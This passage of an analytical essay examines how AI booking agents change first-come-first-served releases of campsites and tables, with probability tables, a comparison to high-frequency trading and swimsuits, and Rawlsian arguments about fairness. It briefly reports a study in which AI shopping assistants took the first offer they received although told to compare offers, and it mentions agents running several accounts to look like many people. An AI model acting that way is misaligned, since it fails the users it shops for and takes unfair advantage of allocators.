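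Many AI bookings also go through channels that the platforms have approved. Google's service in Britain finds free tables through partners such as TheFork, according to City AM's *Google comes for Opentable with AI that books your dinner*. Resy lets diners confirm a reservation inside ChatGPT after they select a time. EMARKETER's *Amex brings Resy to Anthropic’s Claude for easy discoverability* reports that American Express cardholders can look for Resy restaurants in Claude but then go to the venue's website to see open tables. These services reduce the time diners spend searching and filling in forms. But a diner who has to select a time and confirm it must still be present for the booking, and so gains little in a race for tables at noon.

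### From an advantage to a requirement

Agents could affect even people who don't want to use them. Wind argues that as some people gain an advantage from agents, others feel compelled to use them to stay competitive, until the advantage becomes "almost a requirement for participation". Recreation.gov's advice that campers save a payment card before a sale is a small precedent.

The pressure to use an agent depends partly on what people believe about their rivals. A diner who sees a month of tables booked up in 90 seconds may conclude that only bots can get one, and start using an agent whether or not bots took the tables. Agent use could then spread faster than the evidence that bots are winning. It should spread more slowly where agents visibly fail, as on the Indian railway website, or where people can lose their accounts for using one.

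If agents become a requirement, people will pay for their place partly in money. Instinct is free, but Globes reports that some users have offered their invitations for sale on eBay. Jackson expects that searching as heavily as the investor's agent did would require a premium subscription. Ynet mentions Spot, a service that charges $15 to $50 a month to help people get tables that are hard to book.

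A $15-a-month service that saves ten minutes per release pays for itself after five releases a month for someone whose time is worth $20 an hour, two for the lawyer at $80, and 18 for the pensioner at $5. The pensioner has the least to gain from saving time, and would pay mainly because the others no longer have to spend time themselves.

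## What happens when everyone has an agent

How much an agent helps its user and harms everyone else depends on how many other people have one. Both effects are easy to calculate for the 7:00 release, with its 20 places and 200 campers, if we assume that an agent always beats a person booking by hand. Kawale's 21-minute train ticket shows that this isn't yet true on every website.

### From one agent to two hundred

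When one camper sends an agent, her chance of getting a place rises from 10 to 100 percent. The other 199 compete for 19 places, so each has a chance of 19/199, or about 9.5 percent. None of them is likely to notice a loss of less than half a percentage point, but together their losses add up to 0.9 of a place, the same amount the agent's user gained.

Suppose 200 people try to book 20 campsites, and one of them uses an agent that is sure to get her a place. She would have had a one in ten chance by hand, so nine times out of ten she takes the campsite of whoever would have been twentieth. The rest of the time, she would have got a place anyway and nobody else is worse off. The twentieth camper's loss is an example of displacement, which is the loss to a person who would have received the good if someone else had not used a given tactic. That camper loses a whole campsite, but neither the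 camper nor the campground can tell who it was, because nobody knows the order in which the 200 would have clicked.

If *k* campers have agents and *k* is at most 20, a camper booking by hand has a (20 − *k*)/(200 − *k*) chance of getting a place. If *k* is more than 20, agents take every place, and each of their users has a 20/*k* chance. The last column of the table shows how many more places the agents' users get than they could have expected by hand.

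| Campers with agents | Chance with an agent | Chance by hand | Places gained from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 9.5% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 100% | 5.3% | 9 |
| 20 | 100% | 0% | 18 |
| 50 | 40% | 0% | 15 |
| 100 | 20% | 0% | 10 |
| 190 | 10.5% | 0% | 1 |
| 200 | 10% | – | 0 |

The total gain peaks at 20 agents and then shrinks, because the agents increasingly compete with one another. With 190 agents, the ten campers without one have no chance, while the other 190 are barely better off than when everyone booked by hand. The campground's managers might mistakenly think they were 95 percent of the way back to equality, because 190 of the 200 campers have agents.

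When 200 campers compete by hand over six monthly releases, each has a 47 percent chance of getting at least one place. If the same 20 campers send agents to all six releases, that chance falls to zero for the other 180.

A camper improves her chance of getting a place by using an agent, no matter how many others have one. If ten others have one, an agent raises her chance from 5.3 to 100 percent. If all 199 others have one, it raises her chance from zero to 10 percent. That increase is worth $6 to her if she values a place at $60, but it only restores the chance she had before agents existed.

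### A thousand applicants

Other people would probably join the original 200 in competing for the release. According to *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025), agents make it easier to search and make arrangements but also cause congestion. If agents bring the number of applicants to 1,000 and all the agents are equally good, each applicant has a 2 percent chance. On average, the original 200 would get four of the 20 places and the 800 newcomers would get the other 16.

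The number of applicants could rise further. A 2 percent chance of a $60 benefit is worth $1.20, and the minute it takes to instruct an agent costs only 33 cents. Applying would remain worthwhile until there were 3,600 applicants, each with a chance of about 0.6 percent.

The fall from 10 to 2 percent isn't unfair in itself. Some of the newcomers, like the bus driver, couldn't take part before. The original campers had a 10 percent chance partly because people like her were absent, and they have no obvious right to keep her out. But other newcomers may hardly care about camping, and the release now gives them the same chance as her.

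Better agents don't relieve the shortage either. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) examines AI agents that compete for limited capacity, such as charging points for electric vehicles. Using a wider variety of AI models and letting them learn from experience make dangerous overload more likely when capacity is scarce, but nearly eliminate overload when capacity is plentiful. The outcome depends on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents, which, according to the paper, a designer can know in advance. At the campground, however, that ratio falls from one place per 10 applicants to one per 50 because agents make it so easy to apply.

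### The case for giving everyone an agent

If agents make the race unfair because only some people have them, an obvious answer is to give everyone one. With 200 equally good agents, each camper has a 10 percent chance again. Together the campers spend about $67 worth of time instead of $667, and slow hands and early shifts no longer put anyone at a disadvantage. Chances would be more equal than they were in the race by hand. Anyone who objects to agents as unfair has to explain what is wrong with this arrangement.

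Wind told Isaacs that asking everyone to get a better agent "simply creates a technological arms race". This is a real danger, because agents' timing varies much less than people's, so small differences in speed matter more. When campers booked by hand and their requests were spread over two seconds, a tenth of a second's lead raised one camper's chance from 10 to 15 percent. If agents' requests are spread over a fifth of a second, the same lead gives a user about a 60 percent chance. If they are spread over a tenth of a second, that user gets a place every time. Agents therefore have to be much closer in speed than people do for luck to decide the result.

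A refresh race can escalate without changing anyone's chances. Suppose 200 agents each check for cancellations 200 times an hour, the usual rate of the investor's agent in New York. The booking site receives 40,000 requests an hour. Any one user can gain by checking more often, so the others have reason to do the same. If they all check every 0.4 seconds, as his agent did around new releases, the site receives 1.8 million requests an hour and each user has the same chance as before. The site has to pay to handle the extra requests, which the campers hardly notice.

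### The race on the stock exchange

Financial exchanges have had races between machines for years. In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks handled most trades, but today most major markets are almost entirely electronic. Traders post offers to buy or sell at a stated price. If several offers have the same price, the exchange fills the oldest first. It also processes incoming messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so there are no ties.

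This creates a race whenever a posted price goes out of date. Suppose a firm offers to sell a share for £10.00, and a price change in Chicago then shows that the share is worth £10.05. Until the firm withdraws its offer, anyone who buys at the old price gains five pence. Other firms rush to buy while the seller rushes to cancel, and the exchange acts on whichever message arrives first. Because they have all seen the same news, the result depends almost entirely on speed. Economists call this latency arbitrage, and traders call it sniping.

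Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, used exchange data recorded to the millisecond to argue that flawed market design causes the race to trade first. They estimated that one kind of trade, between futures on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks the same index, was worth about $75 million a year. Their theory is relevant to the proposal to give everyone an agent because, in it, one firm still trades first and takes the profit even if many firms see the news at the same instant and respond with the same technology.

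In their model, each of *N* equally fast firms earns 1/*N* of the prize on average, just as each of 200 equal campers has a one-in-ten chance of a place. But a firm that becomes slightly faster than the rest can take the whole prize, so they all keep spending on speed. They have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and space on the rooftops of exchanges. Within about a decade, they went from measuring the race in thousandths of a second to millionths or even billionths. Budish and colleagues want exchanges to process orders in batches instead.

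*Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured how common these races are. Ordinary market data don't show the races because they leave out orders that arrived too late. A legal request by Britain's financial regulator gave the researchers about 2.2 billion messages that traders and the London Stock Exchange had exchanged over 43 days in 2015. The messages covered the 350 largest listed companies and included the failed attempts.

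Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about one race per minute, and races accounted for about 22 percent of trading volume. The winner most often beat the first loser by five to ten millionths of a second. An average race was worth about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues put the total at about £60 million a year in the United Kingdom and extrapolate to about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. They estimate that ending the races would make trading about 17 percent cheaper for investors. The cost per trade is tiny, and they don't think ordinary households need to worry about it when saving for retirement.

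Although every competitor had a machine, six firms won 82 percent of the races. They also accounted for 87 percent of the losses, so they mostly raced one another. Everyone else won about 20 percent of the trading volume in races but had posted 58 percent of the offers that the winners took. If bookings went the same way, the fastest agents would compete fairly evenly with one another, while most people's agents would rarely win.

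### Where campers differ from traders

A trading firm that loses one race to trade a company's shares can enter another about a minute later, so its results over a day come close to its average. But a family that misses the only week in July when both parents are free may have to wait a year. So even when chances are equal, the gap between winning and losing is much bigger for the family than for the firm.

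Traders also pay for speed out of the profits it brings them. No family would build a microwave link to book a campsite, but a company that provides agents to 100,000 people could spend heavily on speed and recover the money from all of them. Campers may therefore end up in an arms race without building anything themselves.

Suppose all 200 campers have equally good free agents, and a company then sells a faster one. The first buyer's chance of getting a place rises from 10 to 100 percent, which is worth $54. Once 199 campers have bought it, the last one has no chance without it and a 10 percent chance with it, so buying it is worth $6. The company can therefore charge all 200 campers just under $6 each per release. Together they pay nearly all of the $1,200 that the 20 places are worth, and they have the same chances as before.

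The money campers pay for a fast agent isn't all wasted, as hours spent in line are, because the company keeps whatever it doesn't spend on speed as profit. But the payment cancels out what campers save from the campground's low fee. Competition between providers would lower the price of a fast agent, provided no provider stayed faster than the rest.

Booking sites are also much less predictable than exchanges. Kawale's agent took 11 minutes just to load the railway's page. Delays like that make luck matter more, but only if the site's filters reject every provider's agents about equally often.

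### Agents of unequal quality

In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) consider how people may differ in whether they can use an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. They expect basic agents to be widely available but inequality to continue in the most valuable uses, with premium tiers offering better reasoning or faster responses. Where extra quality brings little benefit, they think a basic agent may be good enough for most people.

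Giving everyone an agent could plausibly make access equal when the task is filling in a benefits form, because a cheap agent that gets every answer right does as well as an expensive one. In a race, the result depends only on who is faster. If all 200 campers have agents but 20 have a premium version that is always faster, and there are no more than 20 campsites, the other 180 get nothing, just as they would if they clicked by hand.

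The same problem affects "universal basic agency", a proposal that Sharp and colleagues call promising. It would entitle everyone to an agent of sufficient quality, even if others could use stronger agents or more of them. This could help the bus driver with many things, but it would help little under first-come-first-served allocation unless there were also a limit on the strength and number of agents each person could use.

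Sharp and colleagues think an agent's intelligence and access to tools are likely to matter most for inequality in general. But at 7:00 there is little to reason about, so speed and reliability probably matter more. Intelligence does help when the plan fails, as when Kawale's agent switched trains.

Running several agents helps even when each person can keep only one place. If one camper's ten agents compete with 199 others, all equally fast, he has a 64 percent chance of a place and each of the others has about 9.7 percent. Traders in London could have tried something similar by sending the same order through several of the exchange's entry points, whose delays vary slightly at random. Aquilina and colleagues found no sign of this and suspect that the exchange would easily have caught it. A campground would find it harder to catch, since Wind expects agents to use separate accounts, which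 make one person's attempts look like many people's.

People with weaker agents may not realise it. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI models bargained over the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. In two of the four parallel markets, each person was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, against an average price of about $20. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 who had Opus in one of these two markets and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

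The participants were volunteers from one company, so the exact figures may not apply to other people. But *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that people with weaker agents lose money in simulated negotiations, and warned that small differences could add up once many people use agents.

The user's skill may matter too, though the evidence is mixed. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites an experiment in which results varied more when people wrote instructions for negotiating agents than when people bargained in person. In Anthropic's experiment, however, telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

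A weaker agent hurts its user more in a race than in a negotiation, and the disadvantage is harder to notice. In Anthropic's market, a weaker agent cost its user a few dollars per item, but an agent that is slightly too slow at 7:00 loses the whole campsite. Because 90 percent of campers lose anyway, someone whose agent never had a chance sees the same "sold out" message as someone who was unlucky. She would have to lose 29 monthly releases in a row, which takes well over two years, before the chance of losing that many through bad luck alone fell below 5 percent.

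*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) calls it an open question whether this is worse than the inequality people already accept. Online races to book campsites already favour people from somewhat wealthier areas. Agents could narrow that gap if they were all free and equally fast, or widen it if some people paid for better ones. Nobody has yet measured which is happening at campgrounds.

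### AI buyers that take the first offer

Agents may also create new races, because some choose whatever comes first without being told to. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI assistants ordered from restaurants or hired contractors, and other agents represented the businesses. The researchers told the assistants to find a business that met all of a customer's requirements at the lowest price. To do this well, an assistant has to wait for several offers and compare them.

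Depending on the model and the market, most assistants accepted the first offer they received 60 to 100 percent of the time. They almost never accepted the third, though in the most balanced case they chose it 13 percent of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A business's position in the search results made little difference to the leading models, so they weren't just picking the top result.

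The assistants' habits had much the same effect as a first-come-first-served rule, though nobody in this market had set one. A restaurant could gain more by answering quickly than by improving its food or lowering its prices, and the researchers warn of an arms race over response times. If real assistants behave this way, giving everyone an agent would make speed matter even in markets where it didn't before. But the study used models from 2025, and newer ones may wait longer to compare offers. A developer could also program an assistant to wait a minute before choosing, which is easier than persuading every business to slow down.

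### What is equal in a race between equal agents

Campers have equal chances again when everyone who wants a place has an agent, all the agents are about equally fast and reliable on that website, and each person makes only one attempt. Even small differences in speed give some campers a lasting advantage unless random delays are much larger or a different provider is fastest each time. These conditions could hold if, for instance, the campground gave everyone the same booking agent, but they are unlikely to last if companies can make money by selling faster agents.

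Even then, this isn't the kind of equality that the argument about limited effort relied on. In a race between equal agents, winners and losers all do the same thing, which is send a message the day before, and random delays in networks and computers decide who gets a place. This already happens on a small scale at the London Stock Exchange. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly later than the first loser's, but the exchange's computers happened to process it sooner.

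Coming first in such a race is not evidence of effort or keenness. The race still gives everyone an equal chance, but so does an ordinary lottery, which people can check more easily than a set of network delays.

The company that provides the agents, rather than the campground, may run this lottery. If all 200 campers use the same company's agent, the company's computers have to send the 200 requests in some order, and that order may decide who gets the 20 places. Sharp and colleagues describe the firms that control such infrastructure as gatekeepers. The company could shuffle the requests or put its highest-paying customers first, and the campground would see only 200 requests arriving one after another.

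## Is the procedure exploited, or does it lose its legitimacy?

When agents take the places at 7:00, people can blame the agents' users or the release itself. In June 2026, US senator Martin Heinrich mostly blamed the users. He told the head of the Forest Service that bots appeared to be "rapidly securing permits and reservations at release times", according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *In Letter to U.S. Forest Service Chief Schultz, Heinrich Demands Fair, Equitable*. He asked for a clear policy against them. That fits the view that some people are exploiting a fair procedure. But in the full letter, which EIN Presswire reprinted, he also complained that the system appears to reward the most technologically advantaged.

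Blackford comes closer to the view that bots void the procedure, writing in *Lets talk a'bot it* that using one on Recreation.gov "changes the fundamental structure of permit allocation", especially in a first-come-first-served release. If so, someone who loses to a bot has lost a different contest from the one the campground's managers thought they were running.

### The argument in four premises

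The case for saying that agents void the procedure runs as follows:

1. First-come-first-served gives winners a fair claim only if eligible people had roughly equal chances of being early.
2. They have such chances only if the cost of taking part is roughly equal and bounded.
3. AI agents remove both conditions.
4. Without them, following the rules no longer gives winners a claim that losers must respect.

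Nobody appears to have defended all four premises together, but several writers have defended parts of the argument. John and Millum defend the link between fairness and equal chances. They also hold that people owe it to one another to keep a queue's rules only if the queue is "sufficiently just", which is the closest match to the last premise, though they don't discuss machines. Wind told Isaacs that first-come-first-served was "never completely equitable" and that AI can enormously amplify its inequalities.

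*The token race*, a May 2026 essay from Unpredictable Patterns, comes closest to making the whole argument. It argues that most institutions depend on people having limited attention. For example, releasing concert tickets at a set time works because not everyone has time to queue. If people can send a million agents, the order depends on which agents happen to be first, and allocation becomes random.

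The essay is about a queue that no longer works, and it doesn't claim that the winners lose their right to the tickets. It could even support the opposite conclusion, because John and Millum think a queue is fairest when it resembles a lottery, so agents would improve the queue if they really made its order random. But the order isn't random when only some people have agents, which is the case the four premises cover.

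### Fair bets

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) explains how a procedure can make its own result fair. When people divide a cake, the right result is equal shares, and they can reach it by having one person cut the cake and take the last piece. A criminal trial also has a right result, convicting only the guilty, but no set of rules guarantees it. Gambling has no right result apart from the procedure. If people make a series of fair bets, the money each person ends up with is fair, or at least not unfair, whatever the amounts. Rawls calls this last case pure procedural justice.

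The 7:00 release resembles gambling if all 200 campers have equal claims, because then there is no fact about which 20 should win, and only the procedure can make the result fair. But Rawls also requires the bets to be fair, which means that players join voluntarily, nobody cheats, and nobody can expect to gain on average.

A game can fail these conditions with or without a cheat. Suppose two friends bet $10 on each toss of a coin. If one secretly brings a coin with two heads, he is cheating, and taking the coin away makes the game fair again. Now suppose the coin is bent and lands on heads 60 percent of the time, but neither friend knows this. The one who always calls heads gains $2 a toss on average, although both have kept every rule. On the four-premise argument, agents are like the bent coin, because they can make a procedure fail these conditions without anyone breaking a rule.

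Rawls also holds that a fair procedure makes its result fair only if people actually follow the procedure. The agents' users therefore can't be defended on the grounds that the same 20 people might have won by hand. Almost any set of winners could have come from a fair race, so that possibility doesn't make this result fair.

The comparison is limited because Rawls applies pure procedural justice to the main institutions of a whole society. He thinks it natural to divide a fixed collection of goods among particular people according to their desires and needs when these are known. A hospital with one free bed is in that position, and its queue is at best a rough way of finding the right patient. A campground is closer to the gamblers' case, since its booking page doesn't record how much anyone wants or needs to camp.

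### Can a winner have a claim without equal chances?

A restaurant owner may keep the best table for her sister. She can presumably also give it to whoever has the fastest booking software, and that diner will have a good claim to it. Similarly, a patient who reaches intensive care first may rightly get the last bed, even if others lived too far away to have the same chance.

These cases show that equal chances aren't always necessary, but the winners' claims in them rest on something other than having won a fair contest. The sister has the table because the owner gave it to her, and the patient has the bed because waiting to compare candidates could kill him. The premise is more plausible if it requires roughly equal chances only when the winner's claim depends on the procedure having treated everyone fairly.

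Allocators often defend timed releases this way. A later update to KQED's *Can't Get That Camping Spot?* (2017) quotes a reservations official on the cabins at Steep Ravine, in a California state park. A hundred people may log on for eight cabins, he said, and "It's really like a lottery." If so, each person has an 8 percent chance. But if ten of the hundred had agents that always beat people, those ten would get all the cabins, the other 90 would have no chance, and the official could no longer defend the release as a lottery.

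Public bodies also have less freedom than a restaurant owner. A park manager who kept a cabin for his sister would be corrupt, because he manages it for the public. Heinrich relies on this when he says that the booking system undermines Congress's direction to increase fair and equal access to public land. The narrower premise therefore applies most strongly to campsites, swimming lessons and other goods that a public body offers at a low price.

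### How much inequality is too much?

The premise that equal chances require equal costs may rule out too many procedures, since the costs of taking part were never equal. The economist Jonathan Hughes, whose research found an income gap of nearly 5 percent in early online bookings, thinks slow internet connections and booking on a phone instead of a computer may be part of the reason. According to KJZZ's *Do reservation systems at national parks favor wealthy visitors?* (2026), he also found that 60 to 90 percent of reservations nationwide were commonly taken within five minutes.

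If any inequality of this kind makes a release illegitimate, campsite releases were illegitimate long before anyone had an agent, so agents did not cause the loss of legitimacy. If some inequality is acceptable, defenders of the argument have to say how much.

They can answer that fairness comes in degrees, and measure how much of an equal chance someone without an agent still has. An equal chance at the 7:00 release is 10 percent. If one camper uses an agent, everyone else still has a 9.5 percent chance, and few people would say the procedure had changed. If 11 campers use agents, the other 189 compete for nine places, and each has a 4.8 percent chance. Agents for fewer than 6 percent of campers are therefore enough to more than halve everyone else's chance. If 20 campers use agents, the others have no chance.

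Nobody can say exactly where between one agent and 20 the release stops being fair enough, but the cases at either end are clear. Hughes's income gap doesn't translate directly into chances, but many people of modest means could still win with a gap of 5 percent. A release that 180 out of 200 people cannot win would fail any reasonable standard of equal chances.

The premise is also wrong in making equal and bounded costs necessary for equal chances. Entering a lottery may cost nothing, and a nurse who gives up a day's pay to be at her screen at 7:00 has the same chance as the retired man next door, who loses no pay. Costs mattered because they kept people close together. A better premise is that chances in a race stay roughly equal only while nobody can get far ahead, which the limits of the human body used to ensure.

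Those limits were a crude safeguard, and they also did harm. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026), which examines how agents could swamp public offices with applications, points out that making a service harder to use disproportionately deters poorer people and those with fewer digital skills. The hour of day and the slow website limited the retired man's advantage over the nurse, but on most mornings they also prevented the nurse from taking part.

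### Agents that make chances more equal

The premise that agents remove equal chances is false when everyone has an equally fast agent. Effort then has no natural limit, but chances are equal again. Agents therefore don't inherently make a release unfair. Whether they do depends on who has them and how much the agents differ, which can vary from one release to the next.

A release in which nearly everyone has an agent is harder to judge. If 190 of the 200 campers have equally good agents, the other ten lose only one place between them, but each loses their entire 10 percent chance. A polling station with steps and no ramp also treats most voters equally, but a voter in a wheelchair can still object. The ten campers can make the same complaint, and it is stronger if they can't afford or use an agent than if they didn't bother to get one.

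### Expectations and settled rules

Rules can bind people even when they aren't completely fair. Suppose a camper won a place in January under the announced rules, then booked flights and arranged time off work. If the campground cancelled her place in June because too many other winners had used agents, she would have a strong complaint, even if she had used an agent herself, provided the rules allowed it. Rawls holds that a distribution cannot be judged apart from what people "have done in good faith in the light of established expectations".

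It is also often practical to put up with a somewhat unfair procedure, because it at least settles who gets what. If every loser could reject a result by arguing that the procedure had been unfair, hardly any result would last, and the campsites might stand empty while people argued.

These are good reasons for letting the camper keep her place, but they don't show that she won it fairly or give her a claim to win again next month under the same rule. For Rawls, people's claims depend both on what they have been led to expect and on whether the scheme in which the claims arise is just. If someone has come to expect a campsite every summer because her agent is the fastest, the campground needn't preserve the conditions that led her to expect it.

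A narrower argument still holds despite the objections. Where winners' claims to their places depend on everyone having had a fair chance, agents undermine those claims if they let some people get far ahead of the rest. The winners can no longer tell the losers that they lost fairly, though they may have other good reasons for keeping their places.

### If everyone kept the rules

One way to test whether the unfairness comes from abuse is to consider a case without abuse. Suppose the campground allows agents and every user follows the written rules, with one account and one booking each. If 20 of the 200 campers have agents, those 20 still take all the places, and the other 180 have no chance. Nobody has broken a rule, so any unfairness that remains must come from the procedure.

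In most real releases, some people would be breaking the rules and others keeping them, and the same test can separate their effects. Suppose ten campers send one agent each, while a scalper sends five under different names. The agents take 15 places, and the 189 people booking by hand compete for the remaining five:

| Situation | Places left for 189 people booking by hand | Chance for each of them |
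|---|---|---|
| Ten rule-keeping agents, and a scalper with five names | 5 | 2.6% |
| The same, but the scalper may book only once | 9 | 4.8% |
| No agents at all | – | 10% |

Catching the scalper raises their chances by about two percentage points. The remaining five points or so come from people doing what the rules allow. A campground that only targeted fake accounts would solve less than a third of the problem in this example, but most of it if scalpers were common and ordinary users of agents were rare.

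Wind draws a similar distinction in his interview with Isaacs. In his view, an agent that helps one person use a website may be perfectly legitimate, but a network of agents that seems to represent hundreds of people while buying in bulk for one company is very different. He would ask whom the agent acts for and how much one person or organisation acquires. Asking this would identify the scalper but not rule out the ten campers, since each acts for one person who wants one place. Together with the scalper's single permitted agent, the campers would still halve everyone else's chances.

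Public services face the same difficulty. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly argues that many of them rely on slow and confusing processes to hold down demand, because some eligible people get fed up and stop trying. Agents won't give up. A homeowner whose agent appeals against a council tax band is using a right the law gives her. If the office can cope only when most people don't use that right, the homeowner is not to blame for the backlog.

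The test has a weakness, because people can break unwritten rules. Pushing in at a ticket machine is wrong even if no sign forbids it. Perhaps everyone has always understood that campers must click for themselves, in which case the agents' users are cheating. However, campers have long asked relatives to try for them, and executives have used assistants, with little sign that others think this breaks the rules. That custom doesn't clearly cover agents, since it grew up when every helper also had only one body. There is probably no shared understanding at the moment for an agent's user to break.

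If an allocator bans agents, anyone who then sends one is exploiting the release, and Heinrich's first description is correct. But if the campground can't enforce the ban, honest campers will see their chances fall just as they did when agents were allowed, because others will break it. Each person who sends an agent is then abusing the procedure, and together they are also causing it to lose its legitimacy. The duty of fair play weakens too, because it rests on the benefit that people get from one another's restraint, and the honest campers are getting very little.

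### What the winners, the losers and the campground can still claim

Saying that a release has lost its legitimacy could mean that the winners have no right to their places, that the losers needn't accept the result, or that the campground must stop using the rule. One of these can be true without the others.

| What might be void | What it depends on | If rule-keeping agents take all 20 places |
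|---|---|---|
| The winners' title to their places | The campground's word | It stands |
| The losers' duty to accept the result | A fair chance for everyone | They must leave the winners alone, but may dispute the result |
| The campground's right to keep the rule | Its control of the campsites and its duties to the public | It weakens once the campground knows what is happening |

The winners' right to their sites is the hardest to void. The campground announced a rule and confirmed the bookings, so it has to honour them. Other campers can't pitch a tent on a winner's site either, because the campground controls the site and has assigned it to someone else. But the winner's right comes from the campground's promise, so she can't tell the others that they should be content because she was there first.

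The losers therefore have a weaker obligation to accept the result than they would after a fair release. If everyone had clicked by hand, a camper who demanded a new draw would be a bad loser, since he had the same chance as the winners and would have kept the place if he had got it. If agents took every place, the same demand would not be unreasonable, though he would still have to accept the result while the campground considered his demand.

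The campground's right to keep its rule depends on what kind of body it is and what it knows. A private restaurant that doesn't mind giving its tables to people with agents can keep its rule. A public campground that has never heard of agents has done nothing wrong by running a release that they win. Once it learns that agents are winning and has another workable rule, it becomes responsible for the next release in a way it wasn't before. It can honour the bookings it has confirmed and still change the rule for the following month.

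### The swimsuits of 2008 and 2009

Full-body suits similarly transformed competitive swimming after its governing body, FINA, approved the first important one in 1999, as Spurrell (2026) describes in *Swimming's Flip Turn*. FINA's rules already forbade any "device" that might aid a swimmer's speed, buoyancy or endurance, and critics argued that the suit was one. Australia's Olympic committee took the matter to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which ruled in 2000 that FINA's approval was binding, so swimmers who wore the suit were following the rules.

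In February 2008, Speedo launched the LZR Racer, a $550 suit with polyurethane panels. Swimmers wearing it won 94 percent of the swimming gold medals at the Beijing Olympics that year, and swimmers broke 105 world records over the course of the year. Some athletes broke sponsorship contracts to wear it, and Nike let its swimmers use its rival's suit. Within months, other makers were selling even faster suits made of pure polyurethane. Paul Biedermann wore one when he beat Michael Phelps over 200 metres at the 2009 world championships. He had improved his time by four seconds in a year. Swimmers set 43 world records at those championships.

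One complaint was that the suits weren't available to everyone. *Fairness And Performance-Enhancing Swimsuits AT The 2009 Swimming World Championships* (2011) argues that they unfairly influenced who beat whom, because not all swimmers had the same kind and some kinds were clearly faster. The complaint applies directly to agents, which also let people follow every rule and still win because of better equipment. It would lose its force if everyone had the same equipment, as Spurrell reports was largely the case in 2000, when most swimmers from the leading nations had obtained the original suit.

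The other complaint was that the suits did part of the swimmers' work. Phelps's coach, Bob Bowman, noticed that strokes were changing because swimmers no longer had to work to stay afloat. Giving everyone the same suit wouldn't have fixed this. This complaint is weaker against agents because a swimming race has a right result in Rawls's sense, which is that the best swimmer wins, and a suit that does part of the work makes the race worse at producing it. The 7:00 release isn't meant to find the fastest clicker, so if everyone had the same agent, the campground would lose something only if it had been relying on people's efforts to show how much they wanted to camp.

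On 24 July 2009, the member countries of FINA, swimming's governing body, voted 168 to 6 to ban full-body and non-textile suits from 1 January 2010. The Los Angeles Times (2009) wrote that the records might soon carry asterisks, but FINA left its record book unchanged. FINA had accepted that it couldn't keep the rule allowing the suits, but swimmers who won under that rule kept their titles.

However, FINA handled the transition badly. It voted to ban the suits just before the 2009 championships, then let swimmers compete there in almost any suit, although Phelps was soon threatening to boycott the sport until the suits were gone. FINA had some reason not to change the rules days before a major event. But a world record can stand for decades, so later swimmers in ordinary suits had to compete against times set under conditions FINA had already rejected. A campground can honour old bookings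 with much less harm to others, because a booking ends when the camper goes home.

### Can anyone cut into a void queue?

If a release is so unfair that the duty of fair play no longer applies, it seems that nobody does wrong by cheating in it. That would mean people are freer to cheat the more unfair a queue gets, which is hard to believe. Suppose 20 agents are about to take all 20 places, and at 6:59 a man persuades a friend on the campground's staff to book one for him. The user of the slowest agent loses her place, and she can't complain that he broke the rules of a fair scheme, because the scheme wasn't fair.

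Part of the answer is that there is still a wrong, but the complaint is now against the campground, which promised the places to whoever came first after 7:00 and whose employee broke that promise. The woman can hold the campground to that promise even if she has no claim against the other campers, and the man did wrong by getting his friend to break it. The 180 people who were booking by hand have a different complaint, that the campground ran a release in which they couldn't get a place.

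A person whose claim is as good as anyone else's still isn't entitled to settle the matter alone. In the town where the radio failed in half the districts, a woman who never heard about the free firewood might arrive late and find a long line. Her claim to the wood is as good as that of the man at the front, so she can reasonably ask the town to stop and start again. If she takes the last load instead, she replaces one unfair order with another of her own choosing, and everyone else who missed the announcement is no better off.

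A release can also lose its legitimacy between some campers and still bind others. Suppose 200 campers want 20 places, and ten of them have agents that take ten places. The other 190 still compete by hand for the remaining ten. They have no reason to think they lost fairly to the agents, but they are as equal among themselves as before. If one of them enters under several names, he takes advantage of the other 189, who are holding back from doing the same, so he still wrongs them. This reply no longer works once agents take all 20 places, because none are left for the others.

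People who helped to void the release have little standing to use its failure as an excuse. Suppose someone using an agent says that the release has become a free-for-all, so he may as well open ten accounts. He is relying on a failure he helped to cause. His share of the blame may be small, since one agent lowers each other camper's chances by less than half a percentage point. If the rules allowed agents, he may have done nothing wrong until he opened the extra accounts. But he can't claim to be a victim of the unfairness he uses to justify opening them.

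None of this is true of a camper who has tried to book by hand at every release and lost to agents each time. She did nothing to void the procedure, and she now has no chance of getting a site if she keeps booking by hand.

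## What a person with an agent may do

A camper who keeps losing to agents may want to use one herself. An agent could do anything from reminding her of the date to booking ten campsites and reselling nine, so the verdict depends on the use. The verdicts in this table apply only where the allocator hasn't banned agents, because booking with one despite a ban breaks the rules.

| What the agent does | If the release would otherwise be fair | If agents have voided it |
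|---|---|---|
| Reminds its user of the release | Permissible | Permissible |
| Books one place | A minor wrong | Permissible |
| Books one place for someone who can't be there | Permissible at about human speed | Permissible |
| Checks every second for weeks | Wrong | Still wrong, because of the load on the site |
| Holds several places and releases the spares | Wrong | Wrong |
| Books for resale | Wrong unless the allocator allows it | Wrong unless the allocator allows it |
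| Books one place because others have agents | A minor wrong | Permissible |

### From a reminder to a booking

An agent that reminds its user of a release does no more than a calendar. The user still has to keep the hour free and click, so her chance is the same as everyone else's.

In a refresh race, an alert helps the user more than a reminder does, because most of the work is watching for cancellations. But it still leaves other people a chance. Suppose an agent checks every 15 seconds, its user takes two minutes to see the message and book, and a rival checks by hand every ten minutes. The rival gets the place about one time in five. If the agent books the place itself, the rival gets it only about one time in 80.

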